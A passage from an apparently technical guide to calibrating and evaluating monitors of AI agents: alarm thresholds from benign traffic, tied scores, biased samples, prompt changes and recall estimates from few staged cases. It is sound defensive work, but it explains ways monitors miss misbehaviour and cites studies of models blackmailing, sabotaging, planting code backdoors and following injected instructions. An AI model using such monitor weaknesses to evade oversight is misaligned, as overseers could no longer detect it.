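| 598 | highest score | 0.17% | 167 |
| 2,000 | 5th highest | 0.25% | 250 |
| 5,000 | 17th highest | 0.34% | 340 |
| 20,000 | 84th highest | 0.42% | 420 |
| 100,000 | 464th highest | 0.46% | 464 |

Scoring a full week of traffic therefore recovers nearly all of the budget, and it requires only computer time that the organisation would use for monitoring anyway.

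The first row is the smallest sample that works at all. When the threshold is the highest score in the sample, m is 1 and the risk is (1 − α)ⁿ. Keeping this at or below δ requires

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For δ = 5%, a limit of 1% requires 299 benign trajectories, 0.5% requires 598, and 0.1% requires 2,995. The 0.02% limit for alarms that page an engineer at night requires about 15,000.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applied the rule to monitors that read an agent's activations. One benchmark had only 23 independent benign cases for setting the threshold, but a 10% limit needs 29, so Gao's procedure set no threshold and raised no alarms. Gao doesn't count the resulting false-positive rate of zero as a success. A team with too few benign trajectories for its limit should collect more before quoting a rate.

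The tenth-highest score does satisfy a weaker guarantee, since its false-positive rate, averaged over many possible samples, is just under 0.5%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares control on average with control that holds for all but a small share of samples, and notes that the stronger version needs a stricter threshold and typically more data. The choice depends on how long the threshold will stay in place. Errors tend to average out if a team draws a new sample every week, but a threshold set once for a quarter keeps the error of its one sample throughout. For the tenth-highest of 2,000 scores, one sample in twenty gives a true false-positive rate above roughly 0.78%, or 780 alarms a week for three months.

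### Tied scores

Setting a threshold this way works best when no two trajectories have the same score. Language models that grade trajectories on a short scale give many of them the same score, and a threshold can't separate tied trajectories. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) compared three detectors of phishing and spam on the same emails. A small classifier trained for the task produced 1,176 different scores. Two older general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, could return any probability between 0 and 1 but used only 11 and 10 different values, respectively.

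Bista and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate of 1%. When they chose a threshold in the usual way, on a validation set, Claude's rate was 4.0%. Two standard methods of recalibrating scores gave the same result, because the scores took only 11 values and rescaling them doesn't separate emails with the same score. They then set the threshold by rank among 2,000 legitimate emails, using the average guarantee. Claude's false-positive rate fell to 0.8%, and its recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o's false-positive rate fell from 1.5% to 0.1%, far below the target, because it had no usable threshold in between, and its recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%.

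Under the order-statistic rule, a trajectory that scores exactly at the threshold must not raise an alarm. Gao points out that ties then make the rule more conservative than necessary, but still valid. If trajectories at the threshold do raise alarms, every trajectory tied there is flagged, even if the sample needed only one of them. In *PrefixGuard* (2026), which tests early warnings of task failure in agents, a rounding error in an earlier comparison of scores caused tied trajectories to be flagged, which inflated both false alarms and recall in several runs.

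Ties at the top of the scale are the worst case. If 3% of benign trajectories get a 10 out of 10, every threshold that raises any alarms has a false-positive rate of at least 3%. Pramod and colleagues call this minimum the saturation floor. In their tests of planted instructions, a monitor that read the whole conversation and judged whether the tasks in it were malicious gave the top score to 63% of benign trajectories. Those trajectories also contained the planted instruction, but the agent had ignored it. Most of their monitors had a usable threshold when the false-positive rate was limited to 10%. When the limit was 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type on one model had none.

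Moving the threshold by one step can also take a monitor's false positive rate from well under the limit to over it. Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave a single whole number per judgement, flagged about 14% of benign traces at a threshold of 9 and none at 10. A 10% limit therefore required a threshold of 10, where recall was 55%, compared with over 90% for most other models with the same prompts. In *PrefixGuard*, 25 of 48 runs raised no alert on any test trajectory at a 10% limit, because successful trajectories had reached the highest risk level so often that any threshold that flagged it would have exceeded the limit. Auditors would see an empty queue and could mistake it for an absence of misbehaviour.

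Averaging several scores for each trajectory breaks many ties, since the mean of five whole-number scores moves in steps of 0.2. When Bista and colleagues let GPT-4o's answers vary and averaged three of them, the number of distinct scores rose from 33 to 105 and recall rose from 28.5% to 73.2%, with the false-positive rate almost unchanged at 0.5%. Averaging doesn't help with a benign trajectory that gets a 10 every time, and the monitor with the 63% floor already used the mean of five samples.

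A team can also pick at random among tied trajectories. The optimal rule in Neyman and Pearson's theory does this by raising an alarm on everything above the threshold and on a fixed share of what lies exactly at it. Suppose 0.3% of benign trajectories score 10 and another 1.2% score 9. Under a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, the team audits every trajectory that scores 10 and a random sixth of those that score 9. This produces about 300 false alarms a week from the 10s and 200 from the 9s.

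Choosing at random among tied trajectories respects the audit budget but lowers recall. If 2% of benign trajectories and 90% of misbehaving ones get the top score, a limit of 0.5% allows auditors to read only a quarter of the top-scoring trajectories, and recall is 22.5%. Bista and colleagues rejected random tie-breaking because it could treat the same input differently on different occasions. That objection is serious when an alarm blocks an action, but less so when it only adds a case to a reading list. If there is enough computing power, it is better to rescore the tied trajectories with a stronger monitor. The team must then also rescore the tied part of its benign sample with that monitor before setting the threshold.

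### Samples that mislead

The guarantee covers benign traffic that resembles the sample. In one of Gao's tests, on agents that had just read a planted instruction, thresholds set for a 10% limit produced false alarms on 18.7% and 20.0% of test cases. Bista and colleagues give a general bound for a limit α: if the sample and the real benign traffic differ by a share ε (the total variation distance between them), the false-positive rate can be as high as α + ε. The relative increase is largest for small limits. With a limit of 0.5%, a difference in only 1% of the traffic could triple the number of false alarms.

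The way a team collects its benign trajectories can bias the threshold. The most convenient source is last month's trajectories that raised no alarm, but these leave out the highest scores. If the old threshold flagged 0.5% of traffic and the team sets the new one to flag the top 0.5% of the remainder, the new threshold will flag both groups, or about 1% of all traffic. Trajectories that auditors have read and cleared all scored high, so a threshold based on them would be far too high. A random sample of all traffic avoids both problems.

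Some kinds of harmless trajectory may also be missing or too rare in the sample. Pramod and colleagues built traces in which the agent refuses a harmful request before doing anything harmful. With thresholds set to flag at most 10% of ordinary benign traffic, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these refusals on most models. If a group like this made up 1% of real traffic but none of the sample, and 40% of it raised alarms, it would add 400 alarms a week. For the same reason, the sample needs to include harmless trajectories with unfaithful reasoning in their usual proportion.

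A mismatch that raises the false-positive rate soon shows in the number of alarms. The organisation expects about 71 alarms a day, give or take 8. If the false-positive rate has doubled, about 143 will arrive on the first day. Counting alarms separately for each type of task shows where the excess comes from.

Repeated tasks make a sample look larger than it is, because agents often run the same job many times and those runs tend to get similar scores. Srivastava and Paul report that the 758 pieces of agent reasoning in one part of their benchmark contained only 51 distinct texts. If a team set its threshold at the highest score in a benign sample like this, 758 independent texts would support a limit of 0.4% on the false alarm rate, with a 5% risk that the true rate is higher. With 51 texts, the lowest limit the team could support at the same risk is 5.7%.

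When runs of the same task are similar but not identical, the effective sample size lies between the number of tasks and the number of trajectories. A common rough correction divides n by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With 2,000 trajectories, 20 runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the sample is equivalent to about 190 independent trajectories, too few for a limit of 0.5%. Two signs of this problem are that most of the highest scores come from a handful of tasks, and that the weekly number of alarms swings by much more than 22 either way. A direct test is to split the sample by task, set the threshold on one half and count alarms in the other. A random split of trajectories would not reveal the problem, because runs of the same task would end up in both halves.

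Undetected misbehaviour in the sample pushes the threshold up. At a prevalence of 0.01%, about four in five samples of 2,000 contain no bad trajectory, and a single one usually moves the threshold by only one place in the ranking. A common fault can raise it further. If 1% of trajectories contain the same shortcut and the monitor gives each of them an 8, the sample would contain about 20 of them. If only 0.1% of benign trajectories score higher, about two would rank above the shortcuts. The threshold, set at the tenth-highest score, would then be 8, and no copy of the shortcut would raise an alarm, although the monitor had ranked it above nearly all benign traffic.

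In that case the auditors would receive about 100 alarms a week instead of 500, so a queue that stays well below the limit is a reason to check the sample again. Only the highest-scoring of the 2,000 trajectories affect the threshold, so the auditors can check just those. Reading the top 30 takes five hours at ten minutes each. The team then removes any real misbehaviour and recalculates the threshold from the rest. But if auditors wrongly removed three benign trajectories from the top five, the threshold would drop to what had been the eighth-highest score, and the risk of exceeding the limit would rise from 3% to 22%.

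### Changes to the monitor's prompt

A threshold is valid only for the exact version of the monitor it was set for, including the prompt. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much changing only the prompt can affect a monitor's results. It has 1,505 cases of misbehaviour, ranging from insecure code to gaming a test, each paired with a benign answer to the same task. One prompt asks the monitor only for a yes-or-no verdict, another also asks for quotations as evidence, and a third adds a few solved examples. The table gives the share of benign answers that each model flagged, followed by the share of misbehaviour it missed.

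| Model | Verdict only | With evidence | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32% / 36% | 50% / 25% | 48% / 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% / 17% | 53% / 13% | 35% / 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36% / 15% | 58% / 7% | 46% / 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 39% / 30% | 36% / 20% | 29% / 30% |

Asking for evidence raised the false alarm rate by 12 to 22 percentage points on three of the four models, even though the prompt told the monitor to be conservative and report nothing if the evidence was insufficient. Yang and colleagues suggest that having to find quotations encourages a model to read too much into harmless text. The effect depended on the kind of case. For DeepSeek-V3, false alarms rose from 47% to 69% on safety violations but fell from 21% to 15% on answers that might have given in to a user's opinion.

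These are cheap, older models, and the benchmark pairs every benign answer with a closely matched misbehaving one, so ordinary traffic should produce far fewer false alarms. The size of the changes is still concerning. If a new prompt multiplied the false-positive rate in the running example by 1.6, as it did for Gemini, 500 alarms a week would become 800. A yes-or-no verdict also leaves a team with no threshold to adjust, which is the extreme case of tied scores.

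Yang and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt mostly trades misses for false alarms. Their table supports this for GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini, but Qwen3-14B had fewer of both when it had to give evidence. To tell whether a new prompt improves detection or only trades one error for the other, a team should set a new threshold for each prompt at the same false-alarm limit, then compare recall.

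A change can also stop a monitor from producing meaningful scores. Pramod and colleagues found that one model, when they left its default reasoning mode on, used up its output allowance before it reached a score. Their software recorded the lowest score each time this happened. With the same traces and prompt, the AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.500 and the number of distinct scores fell from 303 to 10. They recommend reporting the number of distinct scores to check for this fault, since the count needs no labelled examples.

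Bista and colleagues set out a safe order of work: finish the new monitor, freeze it, score a fresh benign sample, compute the threshold and only then deploy. The same steps apply when a provider updates the model behind the monitor, which may happen without notice. Scoring a fixed set of old trajectories every day would reveal such a change sooner than the alarm count would. Traffic also drifts, so the threshold needs regular revision even if the monitor stays the same.

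### A fixed threshold or the top 500

Instead of setting a threshold, the organisation could sort all 100,000 trajectories by score at the end of each week and give the auditors the top 500. Because misbehaviour is so rare in the example, the two methods would select nearly the same trajectories in an ordinary week.

Reading the top 500 fixes the workload at exactly 500, so there is no need to collect a benign sample or leave a margin for a bad estimate. If a new prompt raises every score by one point, the same 500 are selected because the order doesn't change. Ties matter only around 500th place, where they can be broken at random.

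The main disadvantage of ranking a week's trajectories and reading the top 500 is delay, since nobody knows which trajectories those are until the week is over. An alarm that must stop an agent or wake an engineer needs a fixed threshold. Sorting once a day and reading the top 71 shortens the wait, but reviewers then read as many trajectories from a quiet Sunday as from a busy Monday.

The two methods also differ in unusual weeks. Suppose a new tool produces odd but harmless logs, and 1,000 trajectories that use it score above everything else. With a fixed threshold, the auditors get about 1,500 alarms, which is more than they can read, but they know at once that something has changed. If they audit the top 500 instead, the odd logs fill the list and recall for that week drops to zero, while the size of the queue looks normal. If the 1,000 trajectories were real misbehaviour, the auditors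 would find 500 cases and wouldn't know from the list that there were another 500 below it.

A fixed threshold also makes it easier to apply a recall figure from one week to the next. If 80% of known cases score above 7.4, the monitor's recall is 80% in any week when the threshold is still 7.4 and the misbehaviour is of the same kind. If the team instead reads the top 500 each week, the lowest score on the list might be 7.4 one week and 8.1 the next, depending on what else the agents did, and recall changes with it.

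Combining the two methods works better than using either alone. The organisation can set a fixed threshold by the order-statistic rule and send everything above it to auditors as it arrives. In most weeks this leaves part of the budget unused, and auditors can use it to read the highest-scoring trajectories below the threshold. When more than 500 alarms arrive, they should read a random selection as well as the highest scores, so that they can estimate how many of the unread alarms are real. Recording the lowest score they reached each week shows how far down the ranking they read.

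## Estimating recall from a small number of known cases

The organisation could set its threshold from benign traffic alone, but it needs known bad trajectories to estimate recall, and it may have only a few dozen. With so few, the estimate would be very uncertain even if they were representative of future misbehaviour, and staged cases may not be.

### What 20 cases can support

Suppose 18 of 20 known cases raise an alarm. The observed recall is 90%, but a monitor with a true recall of 75% would do at least this well in about 9% of such tests. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval gives the range of recall values compatible with the count. Its lower end is the recall at which the chance of catching 18 or more is 2.5%, and its upper end is the recall at which the chance of catching 18 or fewer is 2.5%.

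| Cases caught | Observed recall | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 78% to 97% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 94% |

If a monitor catches every known case, only the lower confidence limit on its recall matters. A monitor with recall r catches ten out of ten cases with probability r¹⁰, which is 5% when r is about 74%. Catching all ten therefore supports a recall of at least about 74%, with 95% confidence. To support 90% at the same confidence, the monitor must catch 29 cases out of 29, or 45 out of 46 if the team allows one miss.

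The textbook formula, r ± 1.96·√(r(1 − r)/n), does badly with so few cases. If a monitor catches 18 of 20 cases, the formula gives an interval of 77% to 103%, and if it catches ten out of ten, the interval has zero width. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this formula for language model evaluations with many questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested it on simulated evaluations with known true rates and 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

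Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, which corrects the textbook formula, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. Both give about 70% to 97% when a monitor catches 18 of 20 known cases. They consider the exact interval too wide, because it usually contains the true value more often than its stated confidence level requires. A team that would rather understate recall than overstate it may still prefer the exact interval, because its coverage never falls below that level.

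Anthropic's action classifier missed 57 of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 9 of 52 real overeager actions. The exact interval for the miss rate is about 4% to 7% on the synthetic set and 8% to 30% on the real one, which is wider largely because the real set is so small. The gap between the two rates is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

### Many variants of a few attacks

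These intervals assume that the cases are independent. Testers often start from a few attack ideas and have a language model write many versions of each, so a monitor that catches one version will probably catch most of the others. Suppose a team has 200 attacks, made up of 20 versions of each of ten ideas. The monitor catches all 20 versions of eight ideas, 12 versions of the ninth and 8 of the tenth. It has caught 180 of 200 attacks, but the team has mainly learned that it handles eight ideas well and two badly.

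The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance in outcomes that lies between families. It is 0 if a case's family makes no difference to whether the monitor catches it, and 1 if the monitor always catches either all of a family or none of it. In the example it is a little under 0.5.

The correction for repeated runs of a benign task also applies to families of attacks. It follows from adding up variances. If each outcome has variance σ² and any two in a family of m have correlation ρ, the family's total has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². Independent outcomes would give only mσ². The ratio of the two is the design effect:

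design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so the 200 cases have an effective sample size of about 19 (200 / 10.5). The interval for the team's 90% recall is therefore close to the interval for 18 of 20 cases, which is 68% to 99%. If the 200 cases were independent, the interval would be 85% to 94%.

Writing more variants hardly helps. As families grow, the effective sample size approaches the number of families divided by ρ, so ten families with a correlation of 0.5 can never be worth more than 20 independent cases. The same 200 attacks tell a team much more if they come from more ideas:

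| Families | Attacks in each | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10.5 | 19 |
| 20 | 10 | 5.5 | 36 |
| 40 | 5 | 3.0 | 67 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.5 | 133 |

Epidemiologists face the same choice when they decide how many households to visit in each village. *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* found that surveys with many clusters of three to seven members were the most efficient for strongly clustered outcomes, such as access to drinking water.

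The correlation depends on what you measure. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, calculated it for 112 characteristics of patients grouped by medical practice. The median was 0.02, but the correlation was 0.29 for whether a patient got a kidney test on time, which depends heavily on the practice. Attack families probably have high correlations for a similar reason, since a shared trick largely determines the monitor's input.

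Miller calculated standard errors for ordinary language model evaluations in two ways, one allowing for groups of related questions and the other ignoring the grouping. The first was 1.1 times the second on one reading test and about 3 times the second on another. A ratio of 3 means a design effect, or ratio of variances, of 9. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups beside the number of questions.

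To estimate ρ, a team has to record the family of each case. *Fitness-Related Short Video Engagement and Body Appreciation* surveyed 536 people in 12 groups, but the record of who belonged to which group was lost. The paper could therefore only assume a range of correlations, from 0.01 to 0.10, which gave effective sample sizes from 373 down to 100.

Deciding what counts as a family takes judgement. The injection half of the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues has 1,881 harmful traces from 947 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task. Most combinations appear twice, once with the agent also finishing the user's task and once with the agent abandoning it. All 1,881 traces use the same attack template, a message that claims to come from the user. They give good evidence about how a monitor handles that template across many tasks, but they amount to one case for estimating how it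 handles other templates.

Scoring the same trajectory repeatedly averages out the randomness in the monitor's answers, but it doesn't add new cases, so the differences between trajectories remain. In a worked example by Miller, where questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, repeats remove at most two thirds of the variance.

### Results by family

Recall for each family is more useful than a single total. In the example above, the team would see which two families its monitor handles badly. Readers could also apply their own weights to the families. The overall 90% weights them equally only because the testers happened to write 20 attacks for each.

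If the monitor is a trained classifier, the team should also test it on families absent from its training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on the activations of four language models to recognise malicious prompts, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. In the usual test, where the training and test sets both include prompts from every dataset, the classifier for one model had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and trained on the rest, the AUROC on the held-out data fell to 0.912. Across the four models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 points.

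A classifier can score well on the mixed test by recognising where a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so the format of a prompt often indicated its label. A second classifier could name a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. With one dataset left out at a time, accuracy averaged 82%, but it was 71% on one set of attacks and 43% on another.

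Each round of such a test produces a slightly different classifier with its own score scale, so each needs its own threshold, set on benign traffic. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on detectors of planted instructions, describes an evaluation that fixes a low false-positive rate, removes duplicates across datasets and then leaves out each dataset in turn. This tests whether both the threshold and the ranking carry over to new data.

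A prompted language model has no training step to repeat, but the person who wrote the prompt may have read the test cases.

### Using the same cases twice

Suppose a team writes ten prompts, tests each on the same 20 known cases and keeps the best. If every prompt had a true recall of 70% and their results were independent, the best prompt would catch 17 of the 20 on average, and the team would report 85%. In practice the prompts would tend to miss the same cases, which reduces the overestimate, but a team that rewrites its prompt after every miss may try far more than ten versions.

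Choosing the threshold on the known cases also makes the recall estimate too high. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured this bias with real data from 44,503 people, a tenth of whom had major depression. They treated these people as the whole population and drew 1,000 simulated studies of each size from it. In each study, they picked the threshold that looked best and recorded its apparent recall. In studies of 100 people, which contained about ten cases of depression, recall was 6.4 percentage points too high on average, and the chosen thresholds ranged from 2 to 21. In studies of 1,000 people, recall was 1.8 points too high. When Levis and colleagues fixed the threshold in advance, the bias almost disappeared.

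A threshold set from benign traffic avoids this bias because the known cases play no part in choosing it. It is harder to keep the bias out of the monitor's prompt, so a team with enough cases should divide them before anyone starts writing it. With ten families, the team might use four for development and hold out six. Variants of one attack must stay in the same group, or the prompt's author will already have seen the test cases with different wording. The team develops the prompt using only the development cases, then freezes the monitor and sets the threshold on fresh benign traffic as before. It then scores the six held-out families once and reports the result, whatever it is.

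If the team is disappointed with the result and revises the prompt to fix the misses, those families become development cases, and the team needs new families to estimate recall again.

A team with only seven known cases has too few to divide this way. It can write the prompt from a description of the misbehaviour it fears, without looking at any of the seven, and then use all of them for the test. If a program makes the choices, for example by picking the best of ten fixed prompts, the team can instead leave out one family at a time and repeat the choice without it. This doesn't work when a person writes the prompt, because they can't forget the cases they have read.

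Levis and colleagues also suggest estimating the optimism with a bootstrap, which treats the sample as the population and draws new samples from it with replacement. The team repeats its choice of prompt on each new sample, then compares the winner's recall on that sample with its recall on the original cases. The average difference estimates how much to subtract from the recall measured on the original cases. This too works only for choices that a program can repeat. If none of these methods is possible, the team should report the count and how it used the cases, for instance that the monitor caught six of seven and that the prompt's author had read all seven.

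### Uncertainty in the threshold and in recall

A binomial interval treats the threshold as fixed, which is right for estimating how much misbehaviour scores above 7.4. To estimate how much the monitor catches at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, we also have to estimate the threshold, and an error in that estimate changes recall.

Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011), in their paper on the *pROC* software package, show that the interval for recall depends on whether the threshold or the false-positive rate is held fixed. They used a clinical scale to predict which of 141 patients with a brain haemorrhage would do badly. The interval for recall was 26% to 54% at a fixed threshold of 4.5, and 33% to 69% at a fixed false-positive rate of 10%. They warn against quoting the interval for recall at a fixed threshold without the matching interval for the false-positive rate.

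A bootstrap can include both sources of error. It should draw whole tasks and whole families, not single trajectories:

1. Draw benign tasks at random with replacement, as many as the sample contains, and keep every run of each task drawn.
2. Apply the threshold rule to these trajectories.
3. Draw families of known cases in the same way and calculate the share that exceeds the new threshold.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

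Robin and colleagues found that 2,000 repetitions reliably determine only the first significant digit of an interval and that 10,000 give a fair estimate of the second.

Uncertainty in the threshold widens the interval for recall by an amount that depends on the number of known cases. If the threshold is the tenth-highest of 2,000 independent benign scores, its true false-positive rate lies between 0.24% and 0.85% in 95% of such samples. If benign and misbehaving scores both followed normal curves of equal spread, and recall were 80% at a false-positive rate of exactly 0.5%, recall would range from 72% to 85% across those rates. With 20 independent known cases, allowing for the threshold widens the interval for recall by only about 6%, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few cases. With 200, it widens the interval by about half. A team with 20 cases should therefore look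 for more cases before it scores more benign traffic.

The bootstrap has the same weakness as the textbook formula when cases are few. If the monitor caught ten out of ten known cases by a wide margin, every resample would also show 100% recall. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in small samples, as were intervals using the standard correction for grouped questions. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate, drawn from a common distribution, had the right coverage at every sample size they tried.

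Resampling also can't produce a benign score higher than any in the original sample, which matters when the false-positive limit is very strict. *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves* (2026) develops separate methods for very low false-positive rates. Its ordinary methods rely on an estimate of the curve's local slope, which is unsuitable once the false-positive rate is around 1/√n or lower. For 2,000 trajectories, that threshold is about 2%, four times the limit in the running example.

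### AUROC and recall at 0.5%

AUROC and recall at a strict limit can rank monitors in opposite orders. This matters if a team compares monitors by AUROC, which uses every score, because recall at a strict limit is so uncertain. Suppose monitor A's scores for benign trajectories follow a normal distribution, and its scores for misbehaving trajectories follow the same distribution shifted up by 2.3 standard deviations. Monitor B scores 70% of misbehaving trajectories above all benign ones, but can't tell the other 30% from benign trajectories.

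| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Recall at an FPR of 20% | 93% | 76% |
| Recall at an FPR of 5% | 74% | 72% |
| Recall at an FPR of 0.5% | 39% | 70% |

With ten bad trajectories a week and a false-positive limit of 0.5%, A would find about four and B seven, although A has a much higher AUROC. The AUROC averages recall over all false-positive rates, so rates below 0.5% contribute at most 0.005 to it. Most of A's advantage in AUROC comes from rates at which auditors would receive tens of thousands of alarms a week.

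The partial area is a compromise that covers only the low end of the curve. Robin and colleagues used false-positive rates from 0% to 10% because their clinical test had to be highly specific. The clinical scale and a blood marker had almost the same area in that range, although their curves differed clearly elsewhere. For a false-positive limit of 0.5%, even this range is too wide. Monitors A and B have nearly equal partial areas over it (0.070 and 0.072), but at 0.5% B catches almost twice as much misbehaviour.

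Recall at the limit is the right figure for comparing monitors, but a difference in recall needs its own test. Suppose one monitor catches 18 of 20 known cases and another catches 14 of the same 20. Miller recommends analysing such results case by case, since some cases will be easy for both monitors to catch. If the better monitor caught five cases that the other missed, and missed one that the other caught, only those six cases distinguish them. Two equally good monitors would produce a split at least that uneven 22% of the time, so 18 against 14 is weak evidence that the first monitor is better.

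### Smooth curves and their tails

With 20 known cases, observed recall moves in steps of five points, and one case just above or below the threshold can change the result noticeably. A parametric model replaces the steps with a smooth curve that uses all the scores. *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (2020), a review, describes the most common one, the binormal model. It assumes that some rescaling of the scores makes both groups normal, with benign scores at mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and misbehaving scores at mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

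recall = Φ(a + b·Φ⁻¹(FPR))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a = μ/σ and b = 1/σ. The raw scores need not be normal, because only their order matters. Two numbers, a and b, describe the entire curve.

Fitting a curve lets trajectories in the middle of the score range help to estimate recall at strict thresholds. A team with only 200 benign trajectories has too few to use the order-statistic rule for a threshold that flags 0.5% of benign trajectories. It can still measure recall at 5% and 20%, fit a curve and read off an estimate at 0.5%. If the assumed shape of the curve is right, this estimate is less erratic than a count based on one or two benign scores.

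Estimated recall at a false-positive rate of 0.5% depends heavily on the binormal curve's slope, b, which is hard to estimate from 20 cases. For example, two binormal curves can both have a recall of 71% at a false-positive rate of 5%, but at 0.5% the curve with b = 1 has a recall of 35% and the curve with b = 0.5 has a recall of 54%.

The curve's shape may also be wrong. Suppose 1% of the organisation's benign traffic consists of harmless refusals that monitor A scores above all misbehaviour. Recall at false-positive rates of 5% and 20% hardly changes, and a binormal curve through those two points predicts a recall of 32% at 0.5%. The true recall at 0.5% is zero, because a threshold that strict lies among the refusals' scores. *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves* describes a more gradual version of the problem. If the scores of the group to be detected have a thinner upper tail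 than those of the comparison group, recall falls faster than the false-positive rate as the threshold rises. At a strict enough threshold, the alarms would then be worse than a random selection.

Real data can depart from the model too. *A smooth ROC curve estimator based on log-concave density estimates* (2011) fitted a binormal curve to blood markers from 90 patients with pancreatic cancer and 51 people with pancreatitis, using the mean and variance of each group. The fitted curve didn't match the observed one, but a more flexible method did so closely, assuming only that each group's scores have a single peak and tails that thin out quickly. In the haemorrhage data, Robin and colleagues found that fitting normal distributions directly to the clinical scale lowered the AUROC by about five points, while binormal smoothing changed it by a smaller amount, which could be due to chance.

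An organisation with 100,000 benign scores a week does not need to assume a shape for the benign tail, because it can count the scores there. It could fit a model only to the misbehaving scores, which are scarce, and report the modelled recall beside the plain count. If the two differ by much, the count with its exact interval is safer to quote.

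## Checking what staged examples measure

The interval around a recall of 18 in 20 accounts for chance, but not for faults in the 20 cases. Suppose a share g of the staged cases contains a giveaway, such as a leftover line from the tester's instructions, and the monitor flags all of those. If it catches a share r of the rest, the measured recall is g + (1 − g)·r. With g at 50% and r at 60%, the team would report 80%. Natural misbehaviour contains no leftover instructions, so the monitor in the running example would catch six of the week's ten bad trajectories, not the eight that the reported recall implies.

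Wrong labels, by contrast, make measured recall too low. Suppose a share v of the staged cases isn't misbehaviour because the attack did nothing, and the monitor correctly doesn't flag those cases. If recall on the remaining cases is r, measured recall is (1 − v)·r. Adding more cases with the same faults narrows the interval around the estimate but doesn't correct the error.

### Where positives come from

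Positives are the test cases that a tester has labelled as misbehaviour. Staged ones come from four sources.

| Source | How the tester gets the label | What may give the example away |
|---|---|---|
| Human red team | A person carries out the misbehaviour and records it | Human habits of writing, if a model produced the benign examples |
| Model prompted to misbehave | The tester gave the instruction | Traces of the instruction, or signs of role-play |
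| Model organism | The tester trained the fault into the model | A fixed trigger, or side effects of the training |
| Edited transcript | The tester knows which passage changed | A change of style, or reasoning that doesn't fit the actions |

A human red team gives the most reliable labels. In the audit study by Shenoy and colleagues, the researcher who planted the flaws could list them all. That researcher also did the honest projects, so an auditor couldn't identify the sabotage by checking whether a person had done the work.

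Prompting a model takes far fewer resources, but the tester can't assume that the model did what the instruction asked. When Debsarkar and Nahata asked Claude Sonnet 5 for programs with a deliberate flaw, only 14 of the 623 that passed the public tests had a flaw that worked. Some testers use pressure instead of an instruction. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* (2025) describes an Anthropic test in which models tried to blackmail a fictional employee. The test's lead author, Aengus Lynch, explained that the researchers kept adding lines to the prompt to close off the model's other options. He defended this as a way to show people what the risks look like. The same article quotes a report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that criticised many such tests for having no control conditions. In a set of positives, the control would be the same scenario without the pressure.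 This gives the tester a benign trajectory with the same setting and characters, so a monitor can't use the topic to distinguish it from the misbehaviour.

The natural comparison for a model organism is the same model on tasks that don't trigger the fault, so that any side effects of the training appear in both groups. Edited transcripts, such as the METR runs with the instruction removed from the reasoning, need to be compared with benign transcripts edited in a similar way, because otherwise a monitor could learn to recognise the editing. Edited transcripts pose a further problem for monitors that read activations, because the activations come from a model reading words it didn't write.

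Honest and bad runs can still differ in length when the same models produce both. Debsarkar and Nahata examined five collections of agent transcripts in which the same three models produced the honest and the bad runs. In four of them, the number of characters alone separated the two groups better than chance, with an AUROC of up to 0.802.

### A benchmark that word counts can solve

Debsarkar and Nahata mainly study a public collection of answers to competitive programming problems that researchers use to develop and rank monitors. A positive is a program with a backdoor, which passes the problem's tests but returns a wrong answer on an input chosen by the attacker. People wrote the honest programs, and eight language models released by early 2025 wrote most of the backdoored ones. The standard version has 1,209 training problems, each with one honest and one backdoored program, and 1,375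 test problems with one program each. Of the test programs, 172 are labelled as backdoored.

Debsarkar and Nahata trained a logistic regression classifier on how often each word and pair of words occurs in a program, after removing the comments. The classifier never runs the code and can't work out what it does. Its AUROC on the test problems was 0.806, compared with a median of 0.610 on the same problems for 24 open-weight language models that other researchers had prompted as monitors. Only four of those models beat the classifier, and all four had at least 24 billion parameters. The comparison favours the classifier, which had labelled examples to learn from, but word frequencies should be a poor guide to whether a program fails on one chosen input. The classifier also did well on backdoors that didn't work, ranking them above the honest program in 88% of matched pairs, compared with 94%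 for working backdoors.

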